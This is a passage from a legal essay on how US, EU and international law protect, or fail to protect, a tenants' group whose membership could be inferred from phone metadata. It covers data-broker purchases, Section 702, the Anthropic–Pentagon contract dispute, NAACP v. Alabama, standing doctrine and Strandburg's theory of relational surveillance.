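The last row is uncertain because the Court listed emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things users reasonably regard as their own, even on Google's servers, but did not mention address books.

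The row on messaging logs could change too. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and sending a message could easily be one of those things. Gorsuch wondered whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial", and Alito asked why location data should have more protection than bank records, which can reveal a person's donations and medical appointments. Until a court makes that change, a subpoena for one tenant's call records could reveal the other eleven without breaching the Fourth Amendment.

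### Buying what the police cannot demand

Federal agencies can also buy location data from brokers. According to Just Security, they argue that Carpenter limits only the government's power to compel a company to hand over records, and that they need no warrant when a broker sells the records willingly. In 2020, the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

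Chatrie did not involve a purchase, and its wording offers support to both sides. In one passage, the majority wrote that police intrude on people's privacy "when they demand the information". In others, it described the intrusion as acquiring or accessing the data, which would include buying it. Agencies can add that it is odd to forbid the police to buy what any advertiser can. The best reply is that most people do not know about the sale, so they have not chosen to share their movements with anyone.

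The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids phone and messaging companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give records other than message content to private firms. Most data brokers fall outside the Act, so they can sell those records to the government without legal process.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain kinds of sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) explains that two later bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would also stop such purchases. A critic published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) argues that the Government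 Surveillance Reform Act largely repackages a proposal that Congress had already rejected. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Such a law would have stopped a federal agency from buying the tenants' location data without a warrant, but it would not have stopped a landlord from buying the same data.

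### Section 702 searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers message content as well as metadata. Intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. If an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

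A tenants' group would rarely appear in this collection, but a member might if a relative or friend abroad was a target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* notes that the court overseeing the programme found "persistent and widespread" violations of the FBI's rules, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

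Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, the day after the House failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. Lawmakers disagreed about whether to require a warrant for searches, and President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as temporary intelligence chief had reduced Democratic support for the law. Collection continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. The current one runs until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

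The government estimates that Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to Michigan Public (2026). In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes senior Democrats on the intelligence committees pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrives, and Senator Ron Wyden opposing renewal without major reforms. One plan was to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 other organisations objected to this plan in a letter on 12 November (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, Demand Progress, 2026). Renewal was still undecided on 18 November, the latest date for which the anoni.net article gives the bill's status.

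Even the warrant requirement that the campaigners want would cover only searches for US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, so it would not help a tenant on a student visa. If an agency targeted the pipeline protesters in Kampala, whose WhatsApp messages pass through an American company, it also would not help them.

### Rules for data the government already has

All of these disputes are about how the government gets data or when an official may search it by name. Once an agency holds the data lawfully, few rules limit what software may work out from it. Just Security argues that language models weaken three protections in the rules on foreign intelligence:

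- Deletion: agencies must normally delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft so many justifications that the official's approval became a formality.
- Masking: reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to submit a request, which leaves a record. A model might work out the name from the other details in the report.
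- Searching: the special rules for Americans apply when somebody enters a search term such as a name or email address. An analyst who asks a model who is organising a protest need not enter anyone's name.

These are a critic's predictions, and little is public about how agencies use models on this material. Experiments on identification suggest that a model could undo some masking but would also misidentify people. Agencies could address the third problem by logging every record a model opens, but the published rules do not seem to require this.

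A 2024 policy framework sets separate rules for data that intelligence agencies purchase. It calls for extra protection when a data set contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or reveals their "pattern of life" over an extended period. But each agency decides what those terms mean and which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or requiring a written justification. A broker's records of a whole city ought to qualify as substantial. An agency could more easily argue that an extract covering twelve phones does not, even though that extract is what exposes an organising group.

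The framework accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security restricted the analysis itself. It prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, including freedom of association. This came closer than any other American rule to forbidding a search for the members of a civic group, but an agency could have avoided the ban by giving any second reason, and enforcement depended almost entirely on the agencies' own officials.

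On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced both documents with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires the use of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law but, according to Just Security, gives no details of how agencies should comply. A new framework was due in September 2026, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

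A supplier can also restrict analysis through its contracts. Anthropic prohibited the Defense Department from using its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered that its AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label typically applied to adversaries such as China.

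Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon maintained Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already addressed the same concerns. Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon's position, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it.

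Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. So the two sides disagreed partly about what counts as surveillance. Scott cites a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Scott also cites a New Yorker article suggesting that Anthropic would have accepted analysis of Section 702 data, which includes some Americans' messages.

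Courts have ruled differently because Hegseth made two designations under different statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. A federal judge in California set one aside on 27 August, and the government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors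 uncertain.

A ban on mass surveillance might have prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to search a city's records for tenant organisers. It is less clear whether the ban would have covered an analyst who already had twelve names and wanted to know how those people were connected, because surveillance of twelve people may not count as mass surveillance. The ban also applied only to the use of Claude. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI, though some of these companies, including OpenAI, say that their contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance. These contracts do not limit a police department that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

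### Europe's limits on retention and interception

European courts give call records much stronger protection. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data (who contacted whom, when and from where) for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in Digital Rights Ireland (2014). In Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016), the court ruled that national governments could not require such blanket retention to fight crime either.

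The court has since allowed exceptions. Under La Quadrature du Net (2020), a state may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time if it faces a serious, genuine threat to national security. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep data on particular groups of people or places. A 2024 ruling on France's anti-piracy agency also gave governments more room to retain internet addresses. In Prokuratuur (2021), the court held that police may obtain revealing traffic or location data, even for a short period, only to deal with serious crime or serious threats to public security, and only with approval from a court or independent body. A rent campaign is neither a serious crime nor a serious threat to public security, so this ruling should keep the tenants' call records from the police.

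La Quadrature du Net also set limits on automated analysis, which American law largely does not restrict. A government may require companies to screen all their users' traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security. The screening criteria must be reliable and non-discriminatory, and cannot rest solely on sensitive information such as political opinions or union membership. A person must check each match before the authorities act against anyone. A city-wide search for tenant organisers would fail the national security test.

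These rulings apply when a government imposes duties on communications companies. They do not cover an intelligence service that collects data with its own equipment, and buying data from a broker raises a similar problem. The case law on retention therefore gives a civic group in Hungary little help against the use of Webloc by the country's intelligence service.

Retention rules may also change. In June 2025, the European Commission published a plan for giving police access to data, which included work towards a new EU retention law. An expert group had recommended that the law cover messaging apps as well as phone companies. Depending on its terms, the law might require Signal to record information that it now avoids keeping.

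The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, also limits bulk interception by intelligence agencies. In Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021), the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards. It found that Britain's earlier system had violated the right to privacy, partly because a government minister approved the warrants. The court was not persuaded that collecting metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. The required safeguards govern how agencies choose and search communications, so they might have exposed an improper search for the tenants, but they would not have kept the tenants' data out of the system.

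### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, so it could in principle cover the analysis of data that somebody already holds. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore analyse a civic group's contacts without having to comply with the Act.

Police do have to comply with the Act, but its prohibitions are poorly suited to this problem. One forbids using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. Organising tenants is not a crime, so the ban does not cover a system that predicts who will do it. Another forbids sorting people by their political opinions or union membership, but only when the system uses biometric data such as faces, so it would not cover software that drew the same conclusions from phone records.

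Police systems that profile people during criminal investigations count as high-risk, which brings duties such as keeping records and having a person oversee the results. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The duties would make an analysis of the tenants' records easier to discover and challenge, but would not prevent it.

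The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, would do more against a landlord. It requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, and a landlord would almost certainly have none for tracking tenants' phones to find organisers. But the law might not be enforced. The brokers who gave European journalists free samples of people's movements were subject to it too, and tenants could hardly complain about a purchase they had never heard of.

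## Legal protection of freedom of association

Under the Fourth Amendment, courts ask whether each record deserves protection. Under the First Amendment, the tenants can argue that the list of members revealed by many call records may deserve a great deal of protection, even if a single record deserves little. The First Amendment doesn't mention association, but the Supreme Court has long treated freedom of association as part of the freedom to speak, assemble and petition.

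### The NAACP's membership list

In 1956, Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from the state because it had not registered as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. It supplied almost everything else the court wanted, including the names of its officers and the number of members, but refused to name ordinary members. The court fined it $100,000, more than $1 million in today's money.

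In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a fine imposed on the NAACP for refusing to give the state its members' names. The NAACP had shown, and Alabama had not disputed, that members whose names had been revealed in the past had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. The Court reasoned that people argue for controversial views more effectively in groups, and that fear of exposure would make members leave and keep others from joining. It concluded that privacy could therefore be indispensable to association for a group with dissident beliefs.

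Alabama objected that any reprisals would come from private citizens. The Court answered that those citizens could act only after the state had forced the NAACP to disclose its members' names. A city that passed the tenants' names to their landlord could expect the same answer. Alabama also lacked a good reason to demand the names. It wanted them to establish whether the NAACP was doing business in the state, which the NAACP had already admitted.

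In NAACP v. Alabama, the Supreme Court let the NAACP assert its members' rights on their behalf, because members who sued themselves would have had to reveal their membership. But the NAACP had not objected to naming its officers, so the case offers less protection to a tenant organiser whose name is on a leaflet.

### Donor lists

California required charities to file the names and addresses of their major donors every year, mostly those who had given more than $5,000. Two conservative charities refused. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, even though California had promised to keep the names confidential. The state had a real interest in preventing fraud, but it did not use the forms to start investigations and could have asked for them when it suspected a charity. A rule that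 burdens association has to be narrowly tailored to its purpose, and this one collected information from tens of thousands of charities mainly for convenience.

The majority did not settle how demanding the test should be. According to SCOTUSblog, only three justices endorsed "exacting scrutiny", which requires narrow tailoring but not the least restrictive method available. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court was applying protection developed amid the violence of the Jim Crow era to a very different situation, according to UC Law SF's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California's Charitable Donors Disclosure Law*. Her historical point is reasonable, but the majority's broader rule would be more useful to the tenants because they have no record of reprisals to show a judge.

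The next case began in 2023, when New Jersey's attorney general sent a subpoena to First Choice, a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. He demanded the name, phone number, address and employer of nearly every donor since January 2021. He said the group's fundraising might have misled some donors into thinking it provided abortions, although nobody had complained. Lower federal courts dismissed the group's lawsuit because no state court had yet enforced the subpoena.

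The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 29 April 2026 in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the harm begins when an official makes the demand and lasts as long as the demand is outstanding, because donors have a reason to stay away whether or not a court ever enforces it. The Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and left the lawfulness of the subpoena to the lower courts.

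### Who can sue over surveillance

First Choice knew about the demand because it arrived by post. People who only suspect surveillance find it harder to establish standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. They must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

The plaintiffs in Laird v. Tatum (1972) objected to the Army's domestic intelligence programme, CONUS Intel. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the "mere existence" of a surveillance programme did not injure people who felt inhibited by it. They needed to show some specific harm, present or threatened. The Court never decided whether the programme was constitutional.

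Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013) made it even harder to sue over surveillance. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged Section 702 because they spoke regularly to foreigners whom the government was likely to target. Some had flown abroad to avoid using the phone. The Court ruled five to four that an injury had to be "certainly impending", and that people could not create one by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. For the plaintiffs to be injured, the government would have to target their contacts, choose Section 702 as its method, get a court's approval, succeed in collecting messages and catch the plaintiffs' own among them. If each step had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen about a third of the time.

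Secret automated analysis makes an injury even harder to prove, because people whose phones appear in a database search are unlikely to learn of it. Even a tenant who found out might struggle to identify when the injury occurred if software had scanned a million records and no person had read the tenant's.

TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) illustrates that last difficulty. A credit agency's software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the false flags because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had no standing to do so because their flags had stayed in the agency's files. The case concerned a consumer law, but a government could argue by analogy that wrongly guessing someone belongs to a group does no harm until somebody acts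 on the guess.

### Ways past the standing problem

Leaks have helped challengers most. Edward Snowden disclosed a court order naming a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the ACLU could prove that the government had its call records. In ACLU v. Clapper (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that collecting the records was itself an injury, and that it affected the members' interest in keeping their associations private. The court rejected the government's argument that nobody was harmed until an analyst looked at the records, saying that people could challenge a search by machine even if it might be less intrusive. It also ruled that the programme exceeded the law Congress had passed, so it did not need to decide whether the programme violated the First Amendment.

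A leak also helped Muslims in New Jersey sue the New York police for watching their mosques, shops and student groups. The city blamed any harm on the Associated Press, which had published the police documents. In Hassan v. City of New York (2015), an appeals court rejected this argument and let the case proceed, partly because the plaintiffs, unlike those in Laird, claimed that the police had singled them out for their religion.

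Criminal defendants may learn of surveillance because prosecutors sometimes have to disclose it. In United States v. Hasbajrami, a federal judge held that searching Section 702 data for an American's messages ordinarily requires a warrant. According to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026), the ruling came in January 2025, was the first of its kind and was on appeal. Such disclosure does not help a group whose members never face charges. The ruling also rested on the Fourth Amendment and concerned message content.

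Other recent challengers have relied on official demands. In Media Matters v. Paxton (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let a media watchdog challenge the Texas attorney general's demand for documents before it was enforced. The Supreme Court cited that case in First Choice. It also explained that Laird did not apply because New Jersey's attorney general had targeted First Choice specifically and commanded it to produce names. A group that receives a subpoena is now in a much stronger position, but an agency that can work out the names from metadata does not need to send one.

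### Strandburg's argument

In *Freedom of Association in a Networked World* (2008), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argued that courts should treat inferring a group's membership from communications records much as they treat forcing the group to hand over its membership list. The article calls this practice "relational surveillance".

Many groups now have no membership list to demand. In one of Strandburg's examples, a cycling club turns into a campaign because members start writing to one another about a proposed bike lane. Their pattern of contacts is on record before the campaign has a name, and perhaps before the members think of themselves as campaigners. Analysing these records can therefore expose people who have only asked a question or joined a mailing list. It can also mistake a harmless group for a criminal one, or count someone as a member because of an unrelated friendship.

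The legal argument draws on several earlier cases:

1. In Shelton v. Tucker (1960), the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they had belonged to in the past five years. A map of everyone a person contacts can reveal much the same information.
2. In a 1983 case about bank records, a federal appeals court held that freedom of association still applies when a third party has the information. Members have the same reason to be afraid whether the names come from their group or its bank. The First Amendment could therefore protect call records that the Fourth does not.
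3. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), police measured the heat coming from a house to find out whether somebody was growing marijuana inside. The Court called this a search, even though the heat was already leaving the building. Strandburg compares this to software that draws out a group's structure from records in which nobody could otherwise see it.

A government would then have to show that it had a compelling reason for the analysis, and that its method was accurate and narrow enough not to expose many innocent groups. Strandburg suggests different thresholds for different kinds of analysis.

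| Analysis | How police might use it on the tenants | What Strandburg would require |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping a known group | Get all twelve members' call records to find the leader | Reasonable suspicion that the group is involved in crime |
| Following one person's links | Start with the name on the leaflet | Probable cause linking that person to a serious crime, and reasonable suspicion before following more distant contacts |
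| Searching everybody's records for a pattern | Look for clusters of calls typical of new campaigns | Proof that the method can tell dangerous groups from lawful ones, which Strandburg considered highly unlikely in 2008 |

All three tests would protect the tenants unless somebody suspected a crime. Under current law, a subpoena can be enough to obtain their call records.

In *Don't (Tower) Dump on Freedom of Association*, Blinder (2021) considers phone-tower data from protests and argues that courts should examine a programme's scope, its intent, how it combines the data, and the government's interest. Valeska (2021), in *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*, asks whether the cases from NAACP to Bonta also limit what the government may publish about protesters. But Abdo, writing before the Carpenter decision, observed that courts usually judge surveillance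 under the Fourth Amendment alone, and the Supreme Court did so again in Chatrie.

### Objections to treating inference as compulsion

One objection to Strandburg's argument is that nobody is compelling the group to do anything. The 1983 case partly answers this, because a subpoena compels the phone company even if it doesn't compel its customers. But nobody is compelled when police buy location data. Supporters of the argument can reply that the Court protected lists because people feared exposure, and people fear this however officials learn their names.

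One weakness in that reply is that people aren't frightened by a search they never learn about. Knowing that such searches are possible can frighten them, but this is close to the argument that failed in Laird. Strandburg's best response is that Laird concerned mostly public information and open meetings, whereas call records are not public. I doubt a court would accept this without evidence that somebody had searched a particular group.

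Police also have legitimate reasons to study networks, and courts already allow for this. In one case Strandburg cites, an appeals court upheld a subpoena for a Ku Klux Klan membership list during a dispute over the burning of a house where someone had left Klan emblems on the lawn. A harder problem is that investigators may need to analyse a network to form the suspicion that would justify analysing it. Records of a suspect's contacts can also clear innocent people, for example by showing that those people know only the suspect's family. Strandburg therefore considers letting police obtain the records of a suspect's direct contacts without separate grounds for suspecting each one.

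A cluster of phones may also not be an association in the legal sense. In City of Dallas v. Stanglin (1989), the Supreme Court held that teenagers at a dance hall were not engaged in association protected by the First Amendment. The same may be true of commuters who pass a church hall while tenants are meeting there. Strandburg would have judges ask how likely the method of analysis is to expose groups that do express a view, instead of classifying each cluster. This makes sense because nobody can tell the tenants from the commuters until the analysis is over, and by then it has exposed the tenants. Many judges would resist this test, however, because it would make every large search constitutionally suspect, including searches for fraud or stolen phones.

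Poor accuracy is not a defence under this test, because a search method that wrongly flags thousands of people is badly tailored. Better software would be easier to defend only if it were better at ignoring lawful groups, so a model that found every tenants' group in the city would still fail.

In a paper that discusses Strandburg's work, the Center for American Progress points out that social networks help people associate, so privacy rules that restrict the flow of information can also burden freedom of association. For instance, a rule that stopped neighbours from finding one another online might protect the tenants' names but make it harder to recruit new members.

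### Europe and the United Nations

Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects peaceful assembly and association, including the right to join a trade union. A state may restrict these rights only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as public safety or preventing crime. The Convention binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, and they must comply with judgments against them by the European Court of Human Rights.

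The court applied Article 11 to secret files in Segerstedt-Wiberg v. Sweden (2006). The Swedish security police had kept information about people's politics for decades, including a record of one man's attendance at a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967. Although the applicants had no specific evidence that the files had hindered their political activities, the court ruled that storing information about political opinions and affiliations without justification automatically violated the rights to association and privacy. The judgment concerned files on known individuals, but its reasoning would fit a membership list inferred from metadata well.

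Standing is also easier to establish at the European Court of Human Rights. In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), the applicant could not prove that anyone had intercepted his phone calls. The court heard the case because Russian law exposed every phone user to secret interception and gave them no effective way to challenge it. Zakharov relied on the right to privacy, under which the court decides most surveillance cases.

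The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds more than 170 states, including the United States. It protects assembly in Article 21 and association in Article 22. In General Comment 37 (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 21 as covering indoor and online gatherings as well as the planning and communication beforehand. Authorities must never gather information to intimidate participants, and decisions to collect data about them require independent scrutiny.

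The comment is authoritative but not itself binding, and it concerns meetings more than membership. American courts do not enforce the Covenant directly, because the Senate attached a declaration ruling that out when it approved ratification. The United States also has not agreed to let individuals complain to the Committee. Uganda has, so the pipeline protesters in Kampala could complain after exhausting their options in Uganda's courts, although the Committee's conclusions would not be strictly binding.

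Gina Romero's report to the UN Human Rights Council, A/HRC/62/45, has even less legal force. The Council is a political body of governments, separate from the Committee. It asked for annual reports when it renewed the mandate for Romero's post (see the UN Human Rights Council (2026) programme), but neither the report nor its recommendations bind states. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that an earlier holder of the post called for a ban on indiscriminate surveillance of people exercising their right to assemble. The EU welcomed Romero's report in EEAS's *HRC62* (2026), but this did not oblige EU members to change anything. In their response, LRWC (2026) and other non-governmental organisations called for a binding international instrument on digital surveillance technologies.

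### What a local group could take to court

Suppose the tenants learn from a court file that the city's police obtained their call records and used them to draw up a list of members. They could sue under Section 1983, an 1871 federal law that covers constitutional violations by state and local officials. They would not have to incorporate first, because federal court rules let an unincorporated group sue in its own name to enforce a constitutional right. But at least one federal appeals court has held that such a group is not a "person" entitled to use Section 1983, so a member should also join the case, under a pseudonym if the judge allows it.

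The group would first have to prove that the police had searched its members' records, which is why the court file matters. Sworn statements, perhaps from a tenant who stopped attending after hearing about the list, could then show the effect. First Choice relied on a similar statement from donors who stayed anonymous. The tenants would still have to persuade the court to accept something like Strandburg's argument, because the police had never demanded a list from them. If they succeeded, the police would have to justify the search, and wanting to monitor a rent campaign would not be enough.

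A court could order the police to stop and to delete the list. Damages would be harder to get. Individual officers are immune from them unless they violated clearly established law, and no such law exists on inferred membership. The city would be liable only if the search reflected its policy or custom. If the tenants won, the court could order the other side to pay the tenants' legal fees, and that possibility may determine whether any lawyer takes the case. The tenants could seek an order to stop a federal agency, but Egbert v. Boule (2022) leaves almost no way to claim damages from its officers for violating the First Amendment.

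None of this applies to a landlord who buys the data privately. But the landlord might sue the tenants and ask the court to make them name their members. Judges have often refused such requests when they were too broad. In 1978, California's Supreme Court refused a public port district's request for details of its opponents' involvement in groups that objected to how it ran an airport.

If the landlord instead refuses to renew a member's lease, state housing law may be more useful than the Constitution. Many states forbid landlords to retaliate against tenants for joining a tenants' organisation. To win, the tenant usually has to prove that the landlord knew about the group and acted because of it. A tenant who wins may be able to stay in the flat and can sometimes recover damages.
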